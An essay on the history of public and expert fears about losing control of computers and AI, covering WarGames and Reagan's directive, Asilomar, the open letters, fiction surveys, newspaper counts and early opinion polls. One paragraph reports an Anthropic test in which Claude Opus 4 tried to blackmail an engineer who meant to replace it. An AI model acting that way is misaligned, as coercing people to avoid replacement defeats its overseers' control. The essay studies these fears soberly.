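President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. At a White House meeting on missiles and arms control the next Wednesday, Reagan put down his notes and told the officials and members of Congress the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

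He meant that outsiders could break into military computers. In September 1984, after more than a year of official studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. It warned that government systems were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation", and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. The directive did not address computers that might start a war by themselves. Congress also drew a lesson about break-ins from the film. A 1984 House committee report on computer crime praised the film for showing realistically how a home computer could dial and enter other machines.

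*WarGames* had a documented effect on policy, but the policy addressed only the first half of the plot, in which David gets into WOPR. It did not address the loss of control over an artificial mind in the second half, when nobody can stop WOPR.

Experts were worried about break-ins before the screenwriters of *WarGames* were. According to Kaplan, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, whether a boy could really telephone his way into NORAD's computer. Ware told them it was possible, because some officers wanted to work from home and the machine had lines for them. He had warned about the security of shared computers in a 1967 paper, sixteen years before the film brought the problem to President Reagan's attention. Reagan's directive on computer security might have come eventually without the film, but Kaplan's account makes it hard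 to believe it would have come when it did.

### From Asilomar to the open letters

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel of AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of gene splicing in 1975. One of the panel's three groups took up fears that science fiction had popularized for decades, according to the panel's report.

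The stories thus helped to set the panel's agenda, but its report of August 2009 recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panelists suggested that researchers explain to the public why they were comfortable. They still wanted more research on how to understand and check the behavior of complex systems, to make unexpected behavior less common. Wiener had a similar concern, which people could share without expecting a robot revolt.

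In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in *The Independent* that began by mentioning the newly released film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind survives in a computer. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but could be the worst mistake in history. They cited Good's argument from 1965 and connected it to Vinge's "singularity" and to what Depp's character calls "transcendence".

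They used the film as an occasion to write, and relied on Good's reasoning and recent advances such as self-driving cars for evidence. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, mentioned *The Terminator* when he discussed the dangers of AI on CNBC in June 2014. In August, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In October, he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and reminded them of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. Musk used fiction to explain his concern, but it is unclear whether the film or the book, if either, had convinced him. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that he was also concerned about superintelligence.

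That same month, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped found, published an open letter on AI research. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Horvitz. The letter called for research to make AI beneficial as well as more capable, without naming any film or describing an uprising. It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Other researchers thought even this kind of worry was premature. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

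### Do the films mislead people?

Mark Halpern argues in The American Scholar that science fiction has misled scientists and military officers as well as the public. In his view, a computer does only what its program makes it do, so fears of robots "taking over" are baseless. He finds it "chilling" that anyone would want Asimov's laws to help governments decide matters of life and death. He also thinks the stories do practical harm, because people who believe a military robot makes its own decisions may blame the robot for a killing when they should blame the programmer or the commander who sent it.

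That last point is strong whether or not machines can think. But Halpern also admits that a designer can build in so many layers of processing that nobody can foresee what the robot will do. Like Samuel, he answers the fear of a machine with a will but does little to address the fear of a machine that people don't understand.

Russell believes the danger is real but complains about how people imagine it. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could do great damage. He compared this to the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he quoted Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. He therefore rejects stories about hateful computers, such as Skynet, but uses stories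 in which the danger comes from the instructions.

Bostrom had described a more general problem, which he called "good-story bias", in a 2002 paper on human extinction. People judge which futures are realistic partly by the films they have seen, and films need a struggle that the heroes might win. Hardly any film shows humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, so that outcome may seem less likely than it is. If Bostrom is right, films could make people worry too much about robot armies and too little about dangers that involve no battle.

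The Canadian science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer defended the stories in a 2007 editorial in *Science*, which Halpern quotes. He argued that science fiction had dealt with the control of killer robots decades before governments did and could still be a guide. An article from the IET, a British engineering institution, makes the more modest claim that it would be much harder to explain how AI might threaten society without the doomsday plots, and that people who write open letters about AI would find it hard to avoid them. The Future of Life Institute avoided such plots in its 2015 letter, but Musk and the four scientists who wrote in *The Independent* did not.

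These two views are compatible, because a story can draw attention to a danger and still be wrong about how it works. *WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask a question that experts had failed to get a president to ask in sixteen years. He got a useful answer because he asked a general who could find out, instead of relying on the film.

### The Three Laws and chatbots

AI researchers have occasionally taken Asimov's laws as a starting point for their work. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who were building software agents at the University of Washington, wrote in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) that Asimov had inspired them to ask how to define harm precisely enough for a program to avoid it. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, shouldn't do so by deleting valuable files. They proposed ways to tell an agent which conditions it must never disturb and which it must restore afterward.

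In a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, the computer scientist Cal Newport roughly likened the Three Laws of Robotics to the way chatbots are trained. Developers have people rate a chatbot's answers, then use the ratings to adjust the program so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. In both cases, Newport argues, restraints added to a capable machine prevent the most obvious bad behavior, but the machine still does disturbing things in situations that nobody planned for. One of his examples is a test by Anthropic in which its Claude Opus 4 model, playing an assistant at a fictional firm, tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to replace it. Newport concludes that humanlike intelligence is easier to build than humanlike ethics.

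The comparison doesn't depend on chatbot developers having read Asimov. It works best for "Runaround", where the laws act as forces of different strengths and Speedy gets stuck at a point its designers never considered. However, Halpern's earlier criticism applies here. He calls the laws literary conventions because Asimov ignores the difficulty of building them into a machine. The plots come from finding out what the laws allow, but a robot with the full First Law can't choose to injure someone. Training gives no such guarantee. Some developers, including Anthropic, also write out principles for their models, but training on these principles only makes a model more likely to follow them. Powell can work out what is wrong with Speedy by reciting the three laws because he knows the robot has to obey them, while an engineer can't assume that a misbehaving chatbot has to obey its principles.

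## Counts of the theme in fiction and in newspapers

Asimov described the "hundred-times-told tale" from memory, and the scientists who quoted science fiction picked stories that suited their arguments. Neither kind of evidence can show how common stories about losing control were, or whether they became more common. Several researchers have tried to find out by collecting and sorting stories or articles. The newspaper counts are better than the fiction counts, mainly because newspapers keep complete archives, whereas anyone counting stories has to decide which ones to include.

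### Computer stories in 1962

Marcia Ascher (1962) grouped science fiction stories about computers by theme in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey published in the December issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. Her bibliography lists 28 works of fiction, starting with Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), and all but three date from 1947 or later. She described the themes but didn't count how many stories had each one.

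Her first theme is the conscious machine that turns on its makers, which she judged "no longer seems to be a major theme". Her examples support this. Of the four works she discusses under this heading, three are prewar: *Erewhon*, Hamilton's "The Metal Giants", and Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" from the 1890s, in which a chess-playing machine loses a game and strangles the man who built it. The fourth, "Problem for Emmy" (1952), is about a computer that stops its work to do simple sums and then types "Who am I?" over and over. In Ascher's account, Emmy does not harm its designers, Dr. Manndenker and Dr. Golemacher.

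Ascher offered two explanations. Computers in stories usually can't move around, so writers may have made robots the menace instead, and she left robots out. She also cited the anthologist Groff Conklin, who thought robots had become more obedient in fiction because so many writers had adopted Asimov's laws. Her first explanation weakens her conclusion, since she excluded the machines most likely to revolt. She also left out "The Evitable Conflict", although the machines that run the world in that story are computers.

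Another of Ascher's themes is that mankind will destroy itself by misusing technology. In "The Predicting Machine" (1959), the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in 2200. It answers "One world under God", because human beings will be extinct by then. She thought such pessimistic stories were in the minority, and that more writers wanted to remind readers that people are responsible for what computers do.

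But many of the stories Ascher surveyed show people losing control of computers without a revolt. In "They've Been Working On ...", somebody leaves a small detail out of the program that runs a railroad, and confusion follows. In "Dumb Waiter", a city's computer system gets in the way when the population tries to return three years after a wartime evacuation. Ascher classed both as stories about how literally computers take instructions. In other stories, people have come to depend on machines. The people in Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" have relied on computers for so long that they can hardly believe a man can multiply with pencil and paper. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads*, authors smash the machines that write all fiction and then find that they can't write anything themselves. Ascher's survey therefore suggests that stories about resentful machines with minds of their own had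 faded by 1962, but not that writers had stopped imagining a loss of control.

Ascher's sources also limit what she could find. Eight of the 28 works had appeared in *Astounding*, where Campbell chose the stories, and six had appeared in *Computers and Automation* itself, whose readers worked with computers and perhaps didn't want stories in which computers attack people. She thought "Alicia Marches on Washington", from *The Saturday Evening Post* in 1961, had probably reached the most people. Its heroine tries to return $86.16 that the tax authorities had refunded her by mistake, and discovers that the "boss" of the office is a computer, which tells her it doesn't make mistakes. Ascher called this portrayal of a computer "unfortunate".

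She didn't assume the public had stopped worrying just because the writers had moved on. In August 1961, an editorial in her local paper, the *Ithaca Journal*, had responded to the fear of machines taking over the world by saying that "one can always pull out the plug", presumably because the editor thought some readers needed the reassurance.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed a much larger collection, 300 works of fiction and nonfiction, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the ideas about AI in these works into four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will fulfill their desires but fear that people will then no longer need one another. They hope that AI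 will give them power over others but fear that it will turn against them. Cave and Dihal call this last pair "dominance" and "uprising".

*Colossus* fits the pairing of dominance with uprising rather well, because the protections that keep enemies from tampering with the computer also keep its owners from stopping it.

Uprising means revolt, but Cave and Dihal recognize that control matters to the other pairs too. "With Folded Hands" fits the hope for a life without work and the fear of becoming redundant, because the humanoids do everything and leave Underhill with nothing to do. Mrs. Weston's worry in "Robbie" that her daughter will never learn to get on with people fits the fear that human beings will stop needing one another. A researcher who counted only uprisings might leave out the humanoids, although they control people more completely than Colossus does.

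The four pairs classify what people have imagined, but they don't show how often or in which decades. Other researchers have still found them useful, and some built a survey of the British public around them. Their meaning has shifted a little in later use. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (Abbonato, 2024) summarizes them as background to a study of Twitter posts by leading newspapers in six European countries between 2006 and 2019. Its text pairs uprising with dominance, but its table pairs uprising with security. A country that wants to be safe is not necessarily trying to dominate anyone, so the two versions would sort some stories differently.

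### Counting words in 39 books

In her master's thesis at Leiden University, *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, Manon Beentjes (2023) tried to measure the tone of AI stories by computer. She started from Cave and Dihal's list, kept the fiction from 1950 to 2015 that she could download from the Internet Archive, and added five others, for a total of 39 books. She then drew up two lists of about 70 words each, one related to "helpful", such as "benefit" and "support", and the other related to "doom", such as "destroy" and "extinction".

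The helpful words made up at least 0.10 percent of the text, or one word in a thousand, in 27 of the 39 books, while the doom words were that common in only two. Taken at face value, these books are far more positive about AI than the films Murphy examined, in which machines repeatedly rebel.

Beentjes checked some of the sentences behind these figures, however, and found that many had nothing to do with helpful or destructive machines. Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" has four sentences with helpful words. In one, a character begs the others to help somebody, and in another, the helpful word is "serve", used to say that nothing would ever serve to reduce AM's hatred. The book with the most doom words, *The Ascension Factor* by Frank Herbert and Bill Ransom, is set on a planet called Pandora, and that name is on the doom list. The helpful list includes "function" and "processor",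 which are hard to avoid in a novel about computers.

The method works worst on handover. *The Humanoid Touch*, a later novel by Williamson about the machines of "With Folded Hands", has one of the two highest scores for helpful words, about 0.20 percent. The humanoids exist to serve, so a list that includes "serve", "service" and "help" will give the novel a high score. Williamson meant their helpfulness to be horrifying, and a word count can't detect that. The doom list would not have detected the horror either, because it has many words for destruction but none for obedience, slavery or rule.

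Beentjes also used a program that adds up positive and negative words. In her table, 34 of the 39 books had more positive than negative words in the sentences about AI. But the program that picked out those sentences made many mistakes, such as choosing "It's a nice town with nice people!" from Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives*, a novel in which husbands replace their wives with obedient robots. The novel's tone never drops below zero on her graph. Another program, meant to recognize emotions, classified "School was over and the Easter holidays had begun" as fear.

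Beentjes threw out the results on emotions and acknowledged the other errors, but she still concluded that the genre leans positive and that books don't seem to be a significant cause of the fear of AI. Even perfect counts wouldn't support the conclusion about the causes of fear, because a frightening novel can contain many pleasant words and she didn't study any readers. She also didn't compare the decades, so her figures can't show whether the theme of losing control grew or shrank.

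### Which stories get onto the list

It would be hard to generalize about the genre from these 39 books with any method, because a few authors wrote almost half of them. Six are by Iain M. Banks, best known for his stories of the Culture, a comfortable society that superior machines run for its human citizens. Douglas Adams, William Gibson, Peter F. Hamilton, and the team of Herbert and Ransom wrote three each, which brings the total to 18. The average for the whole genre might be different if Banks had portrayed machines less favorably.

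The dates are also skewed toward later decades. Only *I, Robot* comes from the 1950s, the next oldest story is Ellison's from 1967, and 31 of the 39 books appeared in 1980 or later. Beentjes therefore has nothing from the years when nearly all of Ascher's stories appeared. Nobody can combine the two collections to see what changed between them, especially since Ascher left out robots and Beentjes included them.

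All 39 books were written in English, and their authors don't include Lem, who described a machine takeover in more detail than most American writers of his time. A reader could easily conclude that these fears are specific to Britain and the United States.

Fame is a bigger problem, because it affects almost every list of AI fiction, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. People remember stories that became films, and films need villains, which would make revolt look more common than it was. But people also remember unusual stories. A modern list-maker has never heard of the hack work that Asimov was sick of, in which one robot after another killed its inventor. The list might therefore include "Robbie" and "Reason" but none of the stories Asimov was reacting against. Revolt would then look much rarer in the magazines of around 1940 than it was, and would seem to have become more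 popular later.

A better count would begin with magazine issues instead of famous titles. A researcher could choose a few issues at random from every year, read every story in them that has a thinking machine, and record whether and how people lose control of it. At least two readers would need to do this separately to see whether they agreed. The results would show any trend in what editors published.

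### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who set up the Asilomar panel, later worked with Ethan Fast of Stanford University on a similar count of newspaper articles. For their 2017 paper, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, they collected every article that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all.

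They split the articles into paragraphs, because a person can usually judge a paragraph without reading the rest of the article. They kept only paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents for each paragraph they rated. Three people rated each paragraph, for a total of $3,825.

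The raters used five-point scales to score how closely each paragraph related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked any hopes and concerns they found in it, from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs, military uses and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs that weren't really about AI and grouped the rest by article. An article counted as mentioning loss of control if at least one of its paragraphs did. For each year, they divided the number of these articles by the total number of articles about AI.

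Articles about losing control have to be counted as a share of all AI articles because the amount of AI coverage changed so much. Coverage fell after 1987, when disappointment with AI led to a slump in the field, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. A simple count of articles about losing control would have risen after 2009 even if journalists had been no more interested in the subject than before.

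The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control still rose, and in recent years it was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. Mentions of ethical problems and lost jobs also grew. Yet over the thirty years, optimistic articles about AI in the same newspaper outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

These findings are consistent because loss of control was a rare subject to begin with. The raters found it in 231 paragraphs in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average and under 3 percent of the paragraphs they read. Even if that number tripled, most AI articles could still be about search engines, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. An article can also be hopeful on the whole and include one worried paragraph. The newspaper had not become alarmed about AI, though the figure for loss of control would give that impression if read alone.

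The raters' instructions defined loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI systems and gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples, so a film review could count as a mention. Fast and Horvitz found that AI in fiction came up more often over the years, but they didn't report how many mentions of lost control came from articles about films and books. Some of the increase in those mentions may come from journalists writing about Hollywood films. The examples may also have led raters to look for machines revolting and overlook less dramatic forms of losing control, such as a company that can no longer do its accounts without a computer.

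An article that mentions loss of control isn't necessarily a warning. One that Fast and Horvitz quote, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. It is almost certainly about the Asilomar panel, in which case Horvitz helped bring about an article he later counted. The panel was mostly skeptical, and an article reporting that experts weren't very worried could add to the count as easily as one reporting that they were alarmed.

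### How much the 231 mentions can bear

Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three raters needed to tick a concern before it counted. They tested the possible thresholds on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one rater had ticked for it and deciding whether the paragraph really expressed that concern. Each threshold can be judged by its precision, which is the share of counted paragraphs that really express the concern, and its recall, which is the share of genuine paragraphs that it counts.

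With one vote, precision was 0.81, so about one paragraph in five was a mistake. With two votes there were no mistakes, but the rule missed 41 percent of the genuine paragraphs. Because many of the concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz settled for one vote. They didn't run the same test on loss of control. If the raters did equally well on it, the figures would look like this:

| Votes needed | Precision (military uses) | Recall (military uses) | Loss-of-control paragraphs counted | Of these, genuine |
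|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 | 231 | about 187 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 | about 110 | about 110 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 | about 34 | about 34 |

Recall for one vote was perfect because the test included only paragraphs that at least one rater had ticked. It couldn't detect paragraphs that all three raters had missed, so the true number of paragraphs about losing control could be higher than 187. It could also be lower. Loss of control is a vaguer idea than a military robot, so raters probably find it harder to recognize.

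The trend can hold even if the raters made mistakes. If they misjudged one paragraph in five in both 1988 and 2015, both figures are too high by the same proportion, and the later one is still three times the earlier one. Mistakes would undermine the trend only if they were more common in recent articles. They might have been, because the raters were working around 2016, after the warnings from Hawking and Musk. They could have read those worries into an ambiguous paragraph about a modern machine more readily than into one about a computer from 1988.

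The small number of early mentions is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the late 1980s supplied ten mentions and the later share was exactly three times as high. Three more mentions in the 1980s would cut the ratio to about 2.3, and three fewer would raise it to about 4.3. The share would still have risen in either case, but "more than triple" sounds too exact for counts this small.

Longer articles alone can't explain the increase in mentions of loss of control. An article with ten paragraphs about AI has more chances to mention any given idea than an article with one, so if journalists began to write about AI at greater length, every idea would seem to become more common. But some ideas became less common in the same articles, including the complaint that AI was making too little progress and the hope that it would make work easier.

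So the increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain. But the count begins in 1986, eighteen years after HAL and three years after *WarGames*, so it can't show how the fear changed in the decades after "Reason". Fast and Horvitz tried to go further back with the short summaries that *The New York Times* provides for articles from 1956 to 1986. They found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots, which were too few to measure a trend. In the 1950s "robot" usually meant a guided missile, and in the 1960s and 1970s it often meant something in space. The first death caused by a robot, a factory worker's, appears in the early 1980s.

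### The Reddit check

The title of Fast and Horvitz's paper refers to public perception, but they studied one newspaper as a stand-in for the public. They used Reddit, a general discussion website, to check whether ordinary people were following the same trend.

They used the rated paragraphs from *The New York Times* to train a program to recognize the theme of losing control from a text's words. They ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence", and counted a post only if the program gave at least a 90 percent probability that it was about losing control. In a sample of 100 posts checked by hand, 80 percent of those the program counted were correctly identified. The share of posts about losing control followed much the same curve as in the newspaper.

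This is some evidence that the trend wasn't limited to the editors of *The New York Times*. It isn't evidence about the public as a whole, because Reddit users choose to be there and to write about AI. It also isn't independent of the press, because people on Reddit often post news stories and argue about them. A statement by Stephen Hawking could produce an article and a hundred comments on the same day. The posts begin in 2010, so they can't confirm the tripling, which comes from a comparison with the 1980s.

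### Newspapers after ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz's count ends more than six years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) compared 1,682 AI headlines from the six months before and after that date. The headlines came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, but by less than before.

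They also gave each headline a score for "AI anxiety", built from nine features. The score goes up if AI is the subject of the sentence or does something people normally do, or if the headline contains a question, uses the future tense or is easy to read. It goes down if the headline names real people and places. One feature comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which answered four questions about every headline, including whether it presented AI as something that "can uprise and escape human control". The other three were about AI dehumanizing people, replacing them, or being dangerous because people could use it to do harm. A yes to any of the four counted, so the score can't separate a fear of losing control from a fear of losing a job.

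After ChatGPT, the average score rose by about 11 percent. It fell by about 7 percent in the national papers and rose by about 61 percent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo give separate increases for four of the five regional papers, ranging from 16 to 59 percent, all below the figure for the group. This is probably because each paper's share of the regional headlines changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper with the calmest headlines of all ten, had already been covering AI steadily. The growth rates in the study imply that it supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and only about a third afterward, as the other regional papers increased their coverage. That would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its style.

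The word "anxiety" also implies a judgment. Sanguinetti and Palomo use it for a mistaken picture of AI as an alien thing that acts independently of people, and they recommend that newspapers stop presenting AI that way. Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" implies a similar judgment. An accurate headline reporting that an AI system had escaped its makers' control would get a high anxiety score.

Some press coverage about controlling AI doesn't involve rebellious machines. One of the headlines that Sanguinetti and Palomo found hard to classify, from *The New York Times* in October 2022, was about which people should control generative AI now that it had arrived. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (2026) examines how Spanish online newspapers covered the European Union's law on AI from 2020 to 2024, including the conflict between protecting people's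 rights and encouraging innovation. In the European posts that Abbonato studied, the main concerns were privacy, data security and ethics. These studies measure different things from Fast and Horvitz's, so they can't show whether the share of articles about losing control has kept rising since 2016.

The counts come almost entirely from Europe and the United States, and coverage elsewhere may be different. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the match. The Chinese articles more often presented AlphaGo as no threat. This sample is too small to describe the press of either country, but it is a reason not to treat *The New York Times* as representative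 of newspapers worldwide.

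## Surveys of attitudes to computers, 1963 to 1983

Fast and Horvitz's count of newspaper articles starts in 1986, but surveys of the public go back more than twenty years further. One of the earliest was Robert S. Lee's national survey of Americans. Lee published it in 1970 but reportedly conducted the interviews in 1963, five years before HAL appeared in cinemas.

Lee found two beliefs behind people's answers. The first was that the computer is a useful tool. The second was that it is a thinking machine that acts almost on its own, an idea that people met with awe and a sense of inferiority. The two beliefs were independent, so people who thought computers were useful were neither more nor less likely to be in awe of them.

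Many people could have seen computers as both beneficial tools and awesome thinking machines, so a majority who found computers useful would not show that few people were uneasy about them. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (Morrison, 1983) leaves out this possibility when it summarizes a 1970 study, evidently Lee's, as showing that people held "either" one view "or" the other. The unease wasn't necessarily a fear of losing control, since someone can feel inferior to a machine without expecting it to seize power.

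### Three fears in *Fortune*

A year after Lee's interviews, the business magazine *Fortune* ran a long article on the same worries. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, begins with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines. He then says that three major fears cover everything people worry about, and a machine attacking its makers isn't one of them:

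- Computers will cause so much unemployment that the government will have to intervene on a massive scale.
- Computers will become so intelligent, and even creative, that most people will be left in a humiliating, inferior position.
- Computers will make decisions so neatly that people will stop making the important ones themselves, including moral ones.

Burck thought the fear of unemployment, which he attributed to columnists and commentators, was wrong. For the fear of inferiority, he relied mostly on Arthur Samuel, who had argued with Wiener about the checkers program. Samuel told him that people would remain superior to machines because they had to understand thinking better than a machine did in order to teach it. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought copying the brain's connections well enough was about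 as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck took more seriously the fear that people would hand decisions over to computers. He illustrated it with a warning that David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had published in *Science*. They warned that a computer might choose the route of a new highway from physical measurements alone, and nobody would ask whether the road would be ugly. Military computers might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide anything.

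Burck called the warning one-sided but thought only fools would ignore it. He answered that a company which let a computer do its thinking would lose to smarter competitors. His answer may hold for businesses, but it offers little reassurance about the military computers. If the faster side wins, competition gives each side a reason to remove its officers from the decision, as in Lem's account of the arms race.

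Burck cited no survey, so his list shows only what an informed journalist believed people worried about. Of the worries he listed, Lee's results support only the sense of inferiority.

### What Canadians agreed with in 1971

The Canadian government paid for a much more detailed survey to find out whether people would accept computer services in their homes. The results are in the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972). Interviewers visited 1,030 heads of households across the country in June 1971, a year after *Colossus* came out. They used a form of random sampling, and the Centre put the margin of error at 3.1 percentage points.

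The interviewers read out nineteen statements about computers, some favorable and some not, and asked people how far they agreed. They also asked whether personal information in computer files was likely to reach people who had no right to it. The table gives the answers to that question and to the nine statements that the Centre considered most threatening. The last column is an interpretation, since the Centre didn't sort the worries this way.

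| Statement or question | Agreed | What the worry is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will cause unemployment | 70% | Losing work |
| They can cause serious mistakes because they ignore human factors | 69% | The machine's errors, or people who rely on it |
| They make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | Organizations that use computers |
| They will make people think less | 55% | Dependence on the machine |
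| Personal information is likely to leak from computer files | 53% | Losing privacy to people who misuse the files |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43% | The people who use them |
| They will make life more complicated | 40% | Inconvenience |
| They threaten our personal privacy | 37% | Losing privacy |
| They threaten family life | 28% | Losing one's place at home |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28% | Possibly the machine itself |

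Only the last statement comes close to describing a runaway machine, and it tied for the least agreement. Four percent agreed strongly, and 60 percent disagreed. Even those who agreed may have been thinking of everyday frustrations, such as a long argument with the gas company over a computerized bill, rather than a machine with plans of its own.

The survey provides little evidence that Canadians felt outclassed by computers, although Burck's article might suggest that they did. When the interviewers asked for an overall impression, 60 percent chose "a very efficient mathematical machine", 19 percent chose "just another appliance" and 16 percent chose "an intelligent machine". Only 7 percent of the whole sample thought a computer was more intelligent than the average person. But 35 percent agreed that computers could make some important decisions better than people, and more than half saw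 almost no limit to what computers could do.

### What went with the fear

The Centre also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The largest group, which it named "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", contains eight of the nine threatening statements, all but the one about privacy, so it covers more than a fear of machines escaping control. The statement most closely tied to the group was that people were going too far in using computers, followed by the one about unemployment. The statement about taking over personal lives was tied to it no more closely than the one about becoming numbers. The grouping shows that people who had one of these worries often had the others, but not that a fear of losing control caused them all.

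Two other groups of statements resemble Lee's two beliefs. One covered the benefits of computers, such as their value to science. The other, which the Centre called "Supermachine", contained the statements that computers think as humans do, have almost no limits and make some decisions better than people. The Canadian worries formed a separate group, so a person could be impressed by computers without being worried by them, or the reverse.

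More detailed figures appear in draft chapters that the Centre sent to the government in November 1971, Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971). The draft divides people into four groups according to how many of the nine threatening statements they accepted. The most fearful group thought less of computers in some ways than the least fearful did:

| Statement | Least fearful | Most fearful |
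|---|---|---|
| Computers are extremely accurate and exact | 61% | 28% |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 44% | 30% |
| They can think the way humans can | 10% | 15% |
| There is almost no limit to what they can do | 37% | 59% |
| They are important in scientific research | 80% | 87% |

The most fearful were less likely to think computers were accurate or made good decisions, but more likely to accept the other three statements, especially the one about limits. Perhaps they thought computers could do almost anything, but badly. They seem to have been more afraid of powerful, mistake-prone machines than of superior minds. Their experience fits this reading, since 37 percent of the most fearful had had trouble with computer errors in bills, subscriptions and the like, compared with 19 percent of the least fearful.

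According to the draft, fear of computers also went with low acceptance of them. The two scores were bound to move in opposite directions to some extent, because the Centre calculated acceptance from all nineteen statements, including the nine that made up the fear score. Anyone who agreed with those nine lost points for acceptance. This overlap may explain why the result seems to contradict Lee, who found that people could be in awe of computers and still think them useful.

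### The machine or the people behind it

In the draft, the Social Survey Research Centre guessed that people's hostility was "not directed at the hardware itself" but mainly at those who would control it. The Centre wrote that the public had to believe people were in control of the machine, and then asked "which people". The final report omits this passage.

The Centre's own data give the guess some support. The Centre used a computer program to find which answer or background detail best separated people with high scores for "Depersonalization/Loss of Control" from people with low ones, and the program picked the question about leaks. The 380 people who thought leaks unlikely scored about half a standard deviation lower than everyone else, a moderate difference. A leak requires somebody to hand over the information or go looking for it, so suspicion of other people was the best single sign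 of a general fear of computers.

The complaint about becoming numbers supports the same conclusion. Among people who had some contact with computers or their printouts, 65 percent agreed with it, compared with 51 percent of those with none. They had probably noticed that the companies sending them bills now identified them by an account number. Contact should have reduced the complaint if it came from a fear of the unknown. Ignorance still mattered for some worries, because people without any contact were more likely to say that the use of computers was going too far.

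But the Canadians didn't seem very suspicious of their government. In discussion groups that the Centre held in Toronto before the survey, people doubted the government's efficiency more than its honesty, and nobody seemed to associate a government computer service with "Big Brother". In the survey, 39 percent wanted the government to provide home computer services and 40 percent preferred business. More than half of those who preferred business wanted the government to regulate it. The interviewers didn't ask directly whether people trusted the organizations that already used computers, so the survey didn't directly test the Centre's guess.

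The clearest fear of machines themselves came from discussions in Montreal in late 1970, where the Social Survey Research Centre noted an "overall fear of man being taken over by 'robots'". Some participants called the computer *la savante*, the learned one. Women worried that it would take over their work at home and that only their husbands and better-educated children would be able to talk to it. These worries may help explain what "threaten family life" meant to those who agreed with it.

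The discussions are weak evidence of how common the fear was. Each session involved only a handful of people, and the moderator's script began by suggesting that people may feel they are "not in control of decisions which affect our lives". The Montreal groups also met during a political crisis, after Quebec separatists had kidnapped officials. In the national survey the following June, French Canadians were less fearful of computers than other Canadians. This is compatible with the awe they showed in Montreal if, as Lee found, awe is separate from how people judge a computer's usefulness, and if awe needn't involve dread.

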